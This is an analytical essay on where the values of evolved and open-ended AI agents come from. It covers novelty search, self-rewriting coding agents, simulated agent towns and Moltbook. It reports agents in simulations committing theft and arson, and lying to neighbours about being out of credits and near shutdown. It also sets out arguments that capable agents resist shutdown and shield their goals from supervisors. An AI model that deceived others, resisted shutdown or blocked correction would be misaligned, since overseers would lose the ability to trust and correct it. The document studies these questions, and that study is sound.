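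The program describes each agent's behaviour by a list of features, *b*. The novelty of an agent *x* is its average distance from the *k* most similar agents *yᵢ* in the population and in an archive of earlier discoveries:

novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*b*(*x*), *b*(*yᵢ*))

The formula contains no goal, but somebody has to choose *b*. Suppose the archive holds two creatures that ended up 0 and 1 metres from where they started and attacked nobody. With *k* = 2, two newcomers compare with them as follows:

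| Newcomer | Distance travelled | Attacks | Novelty if *b* is distance | Novelty if *b* is number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 10 m | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Attacker | 0 m | 8 | 0.5 | 8 |

Whether the explorer or the attacker reproduces depends on whether the designer records distance or attacks. Recording attacks would spread the population out, from creatures that never attack to ones that constantly do, rather than make them all violent, because attacking stops being new once many creatures do it. Novelty search is therefore less directive than a reward for aggression, since the designer chooses which behaviors agents will come to differ in, but not how any one agent will behave.

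Researchers who use the method are open about this choice. *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (2013) advises experimenters to pick features they consider relevant to the task. Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021), in *Agent Spaces*, criticise novelty search for relying on the beliefs of whoever makes that choice.

Recording everything to avoid the problem often makes the search worse. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), robots had to share a charging station, and novelty search did relatively poorly when the researchers used a larger set of mostly unrelated features. *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (2022) reports that two novelty methods explored less when they compared the entire final state of the world. The researchers measured exploration by features related to the task, such as position in a maze, so their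 measure also depended on a judgement about which differences matter. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) notes that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted settings, and proposes letting people help choose which candidates to develop.

A neural network can also learn the features, as in *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021). This reduces the need to pick them by hand, but the network can learn only from the observations it receives. If its camera shows where robots go but not what they take from each other, theft will not count as a difference in behavior.

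### Borrowing human judgements of what is interesting

New behaviour is often uninteresting. In *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, Cisneros (2022) wanted to find simulated systems that grow more complex without a predefined objective. He worked with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. Many automata produce only disorder, so he had to develop a measure of complexity to find the interesting ones.

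In 2023, Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced OMNI, a system that uses a language model to help choose an agent's training tasks. OMNI first identifies tasks on which the agent is making progress, then uses the model to select the interesting ones, given what the agent can already do. For example, after an agent has learned to collect one piece of wood, collecting two may be easy to learn but hardly worth the time. A later version, OMNI-EPIC (2024), also uses a language model to write the code for new worlds and their rewards.

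ASAL, which Akarsh Kumar and colleagues introduced in December 2024, applies a similar idea to artificial life. It uses a model trained on captioned images to compare pictures of simulations. It can search for a simulation that matches a written description, for one that keeps producing images unlike its earlier ones, or for a varied set of simulations. In 2025, a successor called ASAL++ added a second model that proposes the next target based on what a simulation has produced so far, so the human designer no longer needs to write each target.

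These systems reduce the influence of the designer's personal taste, but they replace it with judgements learned from many other people. An agent that learns from an OMNI curriculum may have values its designer never considered, but those values will still depend on what people have written about interesting things to do. The designer also chooses the model that judges what is interesting and the wording of the question put to it. Researchers would have to repeat the training with different judges to find out how much the judge matters.

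The judge may also be wrong about what people care about. Models of human interest may not match human values and may favour results that are new but uninformative or misleading, according to *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended AI presented at the machine-learning conference ICML (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026). ASAL's judge also sees only pictures. Creatures that stay close together because they help each other may look much the same as creatures in another simulation that stay close because they prey on each other.

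### An observer in the definition

The definition of open-endedness also depends on who judges novelty. In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined an open-ended system as one that keeps producing artifacts that are novel and learnable to an observer. An artifact can be anything the system makes, such as a behaviour, a creature or a new world.

Sheth and colleagues adopt this definition and state it formally. Let *Aₜ* be the artifact produced at time *t*, and *Mₜ* the observer's model of the system after seeing everything up to then. *L*(*Mₜ*, *A*) is the observer's error in predicting artifact *A*, and 𝔼 means the average.

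- *Novel*: for every *t* < *t′* there is a later time *t\** > *t′* such that 𝔼[*L*(*Mₜ*, *A*ₜ′)] < 𝔼[*L*(*Mₜ*, *A*ₜ\*)].
- *Learnable*: for every *t* < *t′* < *t\**, 𝔼[*L*(*Mₜ*, *A*ₜ\*)] > 𝔼[*L*(*M*ₜ′, *A*ₜ\*)].

Suppose someone stops watching a simulation after day 1. Their predictions have an average error of 2 for the creatures of day 10 and 5 for those of day 20. The creatures are becoming harder to predict, so they are novel. Someone who watches until day 10 has an average error of only 3 for day 20, so the creatures are also learnable. Television static fails the test because watching more of it doesn't help predict the next image. A full test would need the inequalities to hold at all times, which no finite run can establish.

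Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is subjective, since observers can disagree about what is novel. If a population's bodies stopped changing long ago but its members keep inventing new ways to bargain, an observer who records only bodies will conclude that evolution has stopped, while one who follows the bargaining may consider it open-ended. Anyone who applies the definition must choose which observer's judgment to use.

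The choice of observer doesn't affect the agents if researchers use the definition of novelty only to describe a finished run. But if a designer uses the definition to decide which runs to continue, or a program uses it to score worlds, the choice of observer becomes part of the design and can influence what the agents value. In the bargaining example, an observer who records only bodies would lead the designer to end the run just as the agents' social life was developing.

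Neither condition requires the artifacts to be good. A society that kept inventing new forms of cruelty could satisfy both, as long as an observer could learn to understand them. Sheth and colleagues therefore add a separate measure of how well an artifact fits human values. They point out that a system can produce acceptable artifacts today and unacceptable ones later, so a single test is not enough.

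### Control against creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why it is hard to control a process and also let it be creative. They distinguish what the designer hopes to get (the "ideal objective"), what the process selects for (the "explicit incentives") and what the resulting agents pursue (the "agent incentives"). Someone who wants a program to recognise cats can reward it for recognising cats, so the explicit incentive closely matches the ideal objective. Someone who wants intelligence from open-ended evolution may reward only survival and reproduction, guessing that intelligence will follow. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules under which others invent things.

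A regulator has influence but can easily misjudge its effects. Ecoffet and colleagues give examples from biology. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia failed to control a pest and did great damage to other wildlife. The foxes' breeders chose which animals would be parents, whereas the bees and toads multiplied in the wild. This suggests that designers have much less control over values when they change an ecosystem than when they pick the parents, although three cases are too few to establish this.

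Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether perfect control would be desirable. Humans pursue art, justice and knowledge for their own sake, and Ecoffet and colleagues think nearly everything of moral worth came from people moving beyond the incentives of evolution. If evolved agents similarly moved beyond their explicit incentives, the result might be good. But we judge the human departure by the values it gave us, so our approval is weak evidence that an agent's departure would turn out well. Ecoffet and colleagues think whether it would may depend on whether there are objective moral truths that intelligent agents would tend to discover.

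The proposed experiments would test how much control designers have. Researchers could run a simulation partway, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers to see how far they diverge. They could also vary the settings widely to find ones that reliably change the outcome. In the most ambitious experiment, a program would receive an exact description of the desired agents and learn to set the incentives that produce them. If this worked, designers could get the values they wanted without writing them down, as the imagined shepherd did by building an estate that favoured herding dogs.

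Sheth and colleagues write that in open-ended AI, values are "not specified as objectives" and emerge from the workings of the system. They also warn that designers may encode their own values in the process, and do so incorrectly. Both can be true. For example, POET contains no instruction to prefer one style of walking to another, but its limits on difficulty still affect which styles develop.

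Sheth and colleagues propose safeguards that would give people more influence. Designers could keep exploration close to behaviours they know to be safe, and people could decide which artifacts enter the next round. Sheth and colleagues also consider the opposing view that groups of agents may regulate themselves through cooperation, but reply that coordination in a controlled experiment may not last in a longer or less restricted one. This makes the safeguards reasonable, but the more designers rely on them, the less designers can say that the resulting values came from the agents alone.

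### Societies driven by curiosity

Perhaps designers could avoid these choices by giving agents no goals and letting curiosity guide them. *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025), named after the Taoist idea of acting without forcing things, proposes societies of agents that have no external rewards and learn alongside people who tend the shared world. The paper offers a framework without experimental results, so it gives no evidence about what such agents would come to value.

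Curiosity is itself a value, however, because a curious agent seeks certain kinds of experience. Somebody also has to define it. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents in Open-ended Worlds*, for instance, gives its curious agent written objectives, which include discovering what causes what and under which conditions. Even simple definitions can lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent can watch either static on a screen or a neighbour:

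| What the agent watches | Prediction error yesterday | Prediction error today | Reward for being surprised | Reward for improving its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A neighbour | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If curiosity is defined as seeking surprise, the agent will watch static, because it can never predict it, whereas an agent that seeks to improve its predictions will watch its neighbour, whose behaviour it can learn. But it might learn as much by frightening the neighbour as by feeding it, and curiosity alone gives it no reason to prefer feeding. Kindness would have to come from something else, such as the neighbour's ability to leave or retaliate, which depends on the rules of the world.

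Many recent experiments without assigned goals use language models, which already have tendencies from their training. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes an agent that invents its own tasks and remembers what it learns between runs. *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, a March 2026 personal essay by changkun, describes repeatedly giving two AI agents a clean computer and no goal. Anthropic's Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, and OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do list app. This evidence is informal, but the result is striking under the variance test, because all the variation in projects came from which agent changkun used. Leaving out the goal made the influence of the starting agent easier to see.

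A society of such agents can produce more variety. AI Digest runs the AI Village, where several AI agents work on computers over long periods and can talk to each other. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes a week in October when the organisers told each agent to choose its own goal. The agents chose very different projects, including generative art, news digests and bots that used NASA material. They were following an instruction to find a project, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have wanted one without it.

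The organisers tried this again in December. According to AI Digest (2025), the agents at first wrote elaborate documentation of supposed computer bugs. One of the project's creators then reminded them that most of these problems were their own mistakes, and the agents turned to building dashboards and a system to manage their memories. Nobody assigned them these new projects, but the agents took them up only after a person commented on the old ones.

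## Evolution that starts from language models

Most of the evolving agents described so far began as random networks or short hand-written programs. A language model has already learned to predict an enormous amount of human text, and its developer has usually trained it further, for example to be polite and to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers now use such models as the agents in the evolving population, as the source of the changes between parents and offspring, and as the judge that decides which agents reproduce. In each role, the model can introduce values that the experimenters never specified.

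### Agent, source of variation and judge

When the model is the agent, the agent starts with whatever dispositions it got from the text it learned from and the developer's training. In many experiments the model's weights never change, so only the things around it can evolve, such as its instructions, memories and tools.

A language model's influence is easier to overlook when the model generates the mutations. Most evolutionary programs use random mutations. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a 2023 method, Evolution through Large Models, that instead uses a model trained on code to generate them. Such a model will tend to propose the kinds of changes that people make.

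This matters for Price's rule, which the report has used only for offspring that inherit a drive unchanged. When offspring can differ from their parents, the rule has a second term:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E[*w*Δ*z*] / *w̄*

Here Δ*z* is the average difference between an agent's offspring and the agent. If mutations strengthen a drive as often as they weaken it, the second term is close to zero. A language model's changes may not balance out. Suppose polite agents leave slightly fewer offspring, so that selection lowers average politeness by 0.01 per generation, but the model writes offspring that are 0.03 more polite than their parents. Politeness then rises by 0.02 per generation even though selection acts against it. An observer might wrongly credit selection for the rise. A comparison population with randomly chosen parents would reveal the mistake, because politeness would rise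 even faster there.

A model that acts as judge affects the first term, because its approval determines *w*. OMNI's judge of interesting tasks works similarly, but it selects tasks instead of agents.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that lets it run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps 80 times:

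1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools. They had also learned to try a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt, so the evolved system contained its own judge.

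Zhang and colleagues did not write these features, but much of the process was outside the agents' control:

| Part of the process | Could the agents change it? | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, instructions and working methods | Yes | The researchers wrote a simple first version, and the agents rewrote it |
| Language model | No | Anthropic, and OpenAI for solving the Polyglot tasks |
| Tasks and the tests that score them | No | The makers of the two benchmarks, who drew on open-source software |
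| Rule for choosing parents | No | The researchers |

The score is an explicit measure of fitness, since it counts solved tasks. The rule for choosing parents favours agents with high scores and few offspring. In a simplified version, an agent that solves a share *s* of its tasks and has *n* offspring gets a weight of *s*/(1 + *n*). An agent that solves 50% and has four offspring has a weight of 0.1, while one that solves 30% and has no offspring has a weight of 0.3, so it is three times as likely to become a parent. This gives weaker agents a chance to produce stronger descendants. Two agents in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents.

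None of this selects directly for honesty or concern for users. A disposition that does not affect the score can still spread by chance, or because the language model tends to write it into the code. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment over generations, although they found no harmful behaviour in their agents. They suggest adding safety to the score, or giving the system a part that it cannot modify and that can halt the rest. Either measure would express the designers' preferences more directly.

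The researchers also tested whether the evolved code depended on the model it had evolved with. When they swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent's code solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original code. With o3-mini, the figures were 33.0% and 23.0%, so the improvements were largely in the code. The same kind of swap could show whether an agent's values come from what evolved or from the underlying model.

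Later systems let agents change more of the process. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents (2026) can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. People chose that measure, and even an agent that can rewrite its self-modification procedure has to start with a procedure and a model that came from people.

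### Survival by fitting in

An earlier project tried to evolve values instead of coding skill. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) argued in *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* that fixed human values are a poor target for AI because social norms change. Their system, EvolutionaryAgent, uses language models in all three roles.

It simulates a small society from 2000 to 2050. Each agent has a personality, a career and a set of views about the world, life and values. The researchers wrote the first lists of these themselves, including ten attractive personalities and ten unattractive ones. Every two simulated years, a judge model scores each agent on what it has done and how it answers a questionnaire about current norms. The highest-scoring agents survive and reproduce. Their offspring take each trait from one parent or the other, a language model rewrites some of the traits, and the offspring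 replace the lowest-scoring agents.

The norms change every decade. Li and colleagues set the first norms and the direction of change, for example towards sustainable technology that ends poverty and gives everyone healthcare and education. In principle, the behaviour of the most successful agents shapes the next norms. But in most experiments, the researchers fixed every decade's norms and questions in advance to make the results repeatable.

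The evolving population kept its scores fairly steady when the norms changed. Agents that only learned from feedback did worse at the start of a new decade, partly because they still remembered the old norms. Li and colleagues think a varied population is likely to contain some agents that already suit the next norms. This is an advantage of evolution over training a single agent.

But the process selects for agreement with whatever norms are in place, so it would favour cruel agents if the norms were cruel. Li and colleagues say that they make no assumption about whether the norms are biased or oppressive, and that regulators may have to step in if bad ones develop. Part of the score comes from a questionnaire, so the process also favours agents simply for giving answers that fit the norms.

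The judge is another source of influence. Scores varied considerably between judge models, and GPT-4 was the strictest and close to human ratings. Survival depends on rank, so a judge that was equally strict with every agent would not change which ones survive, but it would if it scored some kinds of agent more generously than others. Such preferences could come from the judge's training text or its developer. The models in this experiment are long out of date, but newer judges also have preferences that come from how their developers trained them.

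### The same town with five populations

In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported on a simulated town of language model agents. According to the article, the researchers thought the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to "evolve distinct personality traits". The researchers' own paper, *Emergence World*, from the company Emergence AI (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), describes a town with more than 40 locations, where agents can move about, talk, publish articles, vote on laws, steal, punch each other and set buildings on fire. Agents constantly lose energy and die if they run out.

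The agents there did not evolve by natural selection, because they had no offspring to inherit their traits. New agents could join only if the residents voted for them, and although one population approved a newcomer, none ever arrived. Agents could change only by adding to their memories, diaries and notes.

The experiment is more useful for separating the effect of the starting model from that of the world. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town for 15 days, each with ten agents, and gave every copy the same roles, rules and starting resources. One model ran all the agents in each of four towns, and the fifth had a mixture of all four models. In the table, the crime counts come from the company's blog post, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, and the other figures from the paper:

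| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptive messages | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 3 | 352 | 12 | 15 |

The paper gives a lower count of 237 crimes for the mixed town, but the difference between the models is large with either count. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and found that the general character of each town stayed the same, though they report figures from only one run of each. The results therefore suggest that the starting model explains most of the difference between the towns, but the reported figures don't allow a proper test of the variance between runs. Most of the models tested were also their developers' cheaper ones, and the more capable ones might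 behave differently.

The GPT-5-mini agents all died within seven days because they failed to take the actions that would have kept them alive. The survival rule could only remove agents, because the population was not evolving. If it had been, agents that looked after themselves would have left more offspring, and a drive to find energy could have spread.

Which population looks best depends on the measure. The Claude agents committed no crimes, but they sent 18 confirmed deceptive messages, more than any other population. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, when the town's records showed that it still had some. A lie sent to five neighbours counts as five messages, so the 18 messages represent only a few separate incidents.

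The "self-destruction" in the headline refers at least partly to an agent called Mira, which cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Mira described the vote in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". A model that has learned from human fiction and philosophy can easily produce such a sentence, so the diary is weak evidence of why Mira voted that way.

### What the town's designers contributed

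The agents' instructions gave them the goal to live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfilment, although Emergence AI says that the environment as a whole had no goal. The instructions also gave each agent a role, and some roles encouraged misbehaviour. The conflict mediator's job was to "manufacture productive conflict", and the intelligence specialist's was to "take what you can". Agents needed influence, and their instructions listed punching and intimidating others as ways to gain it, with a reminder that physical violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

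Akkil and colleagues deliberately included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. Whether or not they wanted crimes, they chose to make crime possible and sometimes rewarding. All five towns had the same tools and roles, so these choices cannot explain why the Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and the Claude agents none, but they help explain why there was any crime at all. A variance test on the five towns would miss the influence of these choices, because it measures only the effects of things that differ between towns.

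The instructions also help explain some of the most appealing behaviour. In the mixed town, a Claude agent called Lovely published a statistical study that cited four earlier papers by residents, one of them by the town's other Claude agent. The instructions described scientific exploration as the richest calling in the town, although Akkil and colleagues present the research as self-organised. Lovely also built a brick monument to dead residents. Nobody asked for one, but Lovely's role was to preserve the town's shared history, and a monument is a natural thing for an agent with that role to build.

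### How agents changed in mixed company

The mixed town shows how the same models behaved among different neighbours:

| Model | Violations as a share of actions, own town | Violations as a share of actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The Grok agents changed most. They committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, whereas at their earlier rate they would have committed about 105. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it.

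The agents' behaviour changed, but their values may not have. In the Grok town, one punch led to another within minutes. An agent that hits back whenever somebody hits it will look violent in that town and peaceful among neighbours who leave it alone, although its disposition is the same in both.

The Claude agents' few violations have a similar explanation. All three came from Kade, an agent that had committed none in the Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade may have learned this behaviour from its neighbours, as Emergence AI suggests. It may equally have been disposed to retaliate from the start but not shown it in the Claude town, where nobody had burned down its home.

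The model does not fully explain the violations either. Flora and Mira, which both ran on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the mixed town. A third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed only three, even though its role was to provoke conflict. The three agents differed in their roles and in what happened to them, and one run cannot show which of these differences mattered.

### Drift on Moltbook

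A defender of evolved values could reply that agents might move away from the values their developers trained into them if they interact with other agents for long enough. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seemed to provide evidence of this. Agents posted, commented and voted, while humans were only supposed to watch. Within days, some agents had apparently founded a religion based on crustaceans and written manifestos against humanity.

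In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected about a million posts and three million comments by 148,000 agents. Many agents had a persona, a short description that the researchers treated as a statement of the agent's interests. The researchers used a language tool to measure how similar each agent's posts were to its persona. Of 9,214 agents with enough data, 71% wrote posts less like their persona after their most popular post than before it. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. They conclude that social rewards pull agents away from their stated identities.

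The result shows that agents drifted away from their personas, but this may not be a change in values, for three reasons. First, the measure mostly reflects topics. An agent that describes itself as a gardener and starts posting about politics will score lower even if it seeks the same outcomes. Second, the agents' posts and comments barely matched their personas to begin with. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity was 0.509 on the first day and 0.476 by the seventh, while the median for posts and comments matched with a random agent's persona was 0.491. Third, 57% of all posts came from a craze for trading tokens. An agent that joined in would seem to abandon its persona, but it may have joined because its owner wanted tokens.

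*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports a different result from the same network. It tested whether an agent's next posts were closer to its earlier popular posts or to its unpopular ones. On average they were equally close to both, much as they would be if the feedback had been shuffled at random. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can drift from its persona without moving towards what other agents like. But together they weaken the idea that the community was teaching its members new values.

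Humans also influenced much of what happened. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) estimates how much from the timing of posts. The software that runs the agents wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours scores 0, and one with gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours scores about 1.06. Li treated scores above 1 as a sign that a human was prompting the agent, and scores below 0.5 as a sign that it was acting by itself.

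Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 54.8% scored above 1 and 15.3% scored below 0.5. Li traced six viral phenomena, including the religion and the manifestos, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is an imperfect test, since unreliable computers also cause irregular posts. The test gained some support when a security failure closed the site for 44 hours and every agent had to log in again. The irregular posters returned first, as one would expect if people were operating them.

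### Agents that edit their own instructions

Each Moltbook agent's personality comes from a file called SOUL.md. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes the agents' behaviour as mainly a product of this file. The agents react little to other agents but strongly to edits of the file. An agent can edit the file itself if its settings allow it, and the paper cites a 2026 report by Shambaugh of cases in which this led to personality drift and hostile behaviour. These cases show that such drift is possible, but not how often it occurs or which way it usually goes.

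The residents of Emergence World could similarly record core beliefs in a section of their instructions called the "soul", which took priority over everything else. If an agent added a belief after careful thought, the account of ownership based on reflection would give it some claim to that belief. But the agent would still be reasoning with a model one company had trained, about events in a town another company had built.

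### Whether drift is independence

When an agent drifts from its persona, the persona has lost influence, but another human influence may have replaced it. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) interprets the findings of Feng and colleagues as drift from assigned roles towards the broader behaviour in the models' training data. If so, each agent exchanged its owner's preferences for habits learned from millions of writers and adjusted by a company, both of which would be acquired preferences in Heylighen's terms. The interpretation is plausible, but Feng and colleagues measured only how far the posts were from the persona, not what they were moving towards.

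Researchers could test what shapes agents' values by giving several personas to agents on several models, placing them in several communities and letting them rewrite their own instructions for months. The model would be the main influence if agents on the same model ended up alike whatever their first persona, and the community would be if agents in the same community ended up alike whatever their model. In the second case, researchers would still have to find out where the community's norms came from, since its members might all have learned from much the same books and websites.

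Even if every agent in such an experiment arrived at the same values, the reason could be that they were all trained on human text. To rule that out, at least some agents would have to start from something else, as the digital organisms of Tierra and Avida did. But those organisms never developed anything as complex as a moral view.

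## Whether different designs lead to the same values

The best argument for defenders of evolved values is the prediction that agents starting from scratch in very different worlds would develop the same values. Defenders can accept that every designer chooses a world, a starting population and a rule for reproduction, and reply that these choices make no difference in the end. Suppose that swimmers in a virtual ocean, traders on a grid and programs in a strip of memory all came to value fair dealing, although their designers agreed on nothing. No single designer's choice would explain the value, since another choice would have led to the same result.

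Even if agents from very different designs developed the same value, that value might still depend on a designer's choice. It could come from something all the designs share, such as death by starvation, which somebody could have left out. The shared value could also be bad, as it would be if every world produced cruelty. A defender therefore has to explain both why agents from such different worlds would agree and what they would agree on.

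### Means that suit almost any goal

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would behave alike in some ways whatever their goals. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess cannot win once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself. More money and computing power would help it win more games, and would also help a system whose goal was to cure diseases. This is known as *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with different final goals have reasons to seek the same means.

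A small calculation shows why the argument covers so many goals. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten situations and is switched off in only one of them. If its goal ranks the ten in random order, there is a 90% chance that the top-ranked situation is one in which it keeps running. With *n* situations in which it keeps running and one in which it is switched off, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 as *n* grows.

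But this treats every ranking as equally likely, and designers don't draw goals at random. A designer who wants an agent to accept being switched off can try to give it a goal that ranks shutdown first whenever its owner asks for it. Omohundro allowed for this, describing his drives as tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them.

Even where the drives appear, the agents' final goals remain as different as before. The chess player and the system that cures diseases might compete for the same computers while working toward completely different futures. Judged by behaviour alone, their avoidance of shutdown counts as a value, but an experimenter could offer a trade to test whether it is only a means. An agent that keeps itself running only to plant trees should agree to shut down if a better planter takes over, while an agent that values survival for its own sake should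 refuse.

Evolved agents may well refuse, because selection can give them a direct aversion to whatever kills them. But a shared drive to survive gives little reason to expect benevolence, since Omohundro warned that such systems would be dangerous unless carefully designed.

One of his drives even makes other kinds of agreement less likely. A system that wants to win at chess will expect fewer wins if somebody changes its goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. Dale and Saad (2024) similarly argue in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that many values would lead an AI to preserve them rather than let a supervisor change them. If capable agents protect the final goals they start with, the effects of their designers' different choices will last.

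### Whether competition washes out starting values

A defender can reply that competition limits which goals agents can keep. Agents that enjoy hard work will gather more resources than agents that prefer leisure, so their share of the population will grow whatever mix the designer began with. Given enough time, the survivors' values would depend on which values help agents compete rather than on the starting mix.

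This is less certain for clever agents. One that loves leisure can see that it would lose to its rivals if it were idle, so it can work as hard as they do now and rest once it has won. But it must make sure that its copies and successors still love leisure, and checking them takes effort. Suppose a lineage that checks grows by 2% per step and one that doesn't check grows by 3%. If they start out the same size, the one that doesn't check will make up 99% of the total after about 470 steps.

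Too little checking is also a disadvantage, because an agent's descendants may then not share its values. Selection may therefore favour an intermediate amount of checking, which lets some starting values persist and others drift.

A simple model shows what competition can and cannot wash out. Suppose that in each generation a cooperative population has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning hostile, and a hostile one has a 3 in 10,000 chance of turning cooperative. If *p*₀ is the probability that a population is cooperative at the start, the probability after *t* generations is

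*pₜ* = 0.75 + (*p*₀ − 0.75)(1 − 0.0004)*ᵗ*

In this model, the effect of the starting agents halves about every 1,700 generations and is almost gone after 20,000. Whether a designer began with cooperative agents or violent ones, the population would end up cooperative about 75% of the time. But that figure depends on the chance that an uncooperative population becomes cooperative and the chance that a cooperative one stops being so, and the rules of the world determine both. If another designer's rules swapped the two chances, the figure would be 25%.

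Selection can also preserve a starting difference. Suppose two conventions for dividing food are equally good, and agents do better when they follow the same one as their neighbours. The convention that most agents follow at the start will usually take over. Two populations in which 49% and 51% of agents start with the first convention will therefore usually end up with different conventions, and stronger selection only gets them there sooner.

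### Replaying evolution

Experiments can show how much a population's past still affects it. Bundy (2021), in *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape*, traces the idea to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who in 1989 imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, describe two possible outcomes. Selection may find the same solutions every time if the environment allows only a few good ones, or the result may depend on accidents, such as the order in which mutations arise.

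Michael Travisano and colleagues tested this with the bacterium *E. coli*. Twelve populations first evolved separately for 2,000 generations on the sugar glucose. The researchers then took three clones from each population and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on another sugar, maltose. According to Bundy and colleagues, evolving on maltose largely erased the fitness differences that had built up on glucose. Travisano and colleagues suspected that this would not always happen, and that over much longer periods a population's history might have effects that even intense selection could not remove.

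In 2004, Wagenaar and Adami reported a similar experiment with digital organisms in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*. They evolved several clones of populations that had adapted to one environment and measured how well the clones did in new ones. The clones adapted quickly, although their history still had a significant effect on their fitness. Adaptation dominated when the old and new environments were very different, while history was more prominent and adaptation slower when they were similar. In both cases, populations quickly lost the ability to perform computations that the new environment no longer rewarded.

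This result is mixed for the washing-out argument. Competition removes behaviours that are no longer useful, but it puts little pressure on populations to replace those that still work. Populations with different ways of robbing their neighbours would probably keep those differences if they moved to another world where robbery was useful, but most would give up robbery in a world where it used energy and gained them nothing.

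Bundy and colleagues tested Travisano's suspicion in Avida by varying how long populations had spent in their old world. The founders had evolved there for 20,000, 100,000 or 500,000 updates, Avida's unit of time. The longest period covered about 66,000 generations. All their descendants then evolved for 100,000 updates in a new world.

In the world that kept the old rewards, history contributed about as much as adaptation to final fitness after the longest past, but adaptation contributed several times as much as history after the shortest. In the world with only new rewards, adaptation contributed more than history within a few thousand updates, even after the longest past. All ten original lineages showed this difference between the two worlds, which would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

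Genome length, by contrast, differed more among founders the longer they had evolved separately, and their descendants kept those differences in both new worlds. Values that, like genome length, have little effect on reproduction might also diverge more between runs as evolution continues.

All of these populations descended from one ancestor, and other work shows that the choice of ancestor can have permanent effects. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) describes a search through about 280 billion short Avida genomes, of which 914 could copy themselves. How the first self-copier copied itself determined which new traits its descendants evolved, probably because some self-copiers could grow longer genomes more easily than others. Whoever picks the ancestor may therefore limit what can evolve long afterwards.

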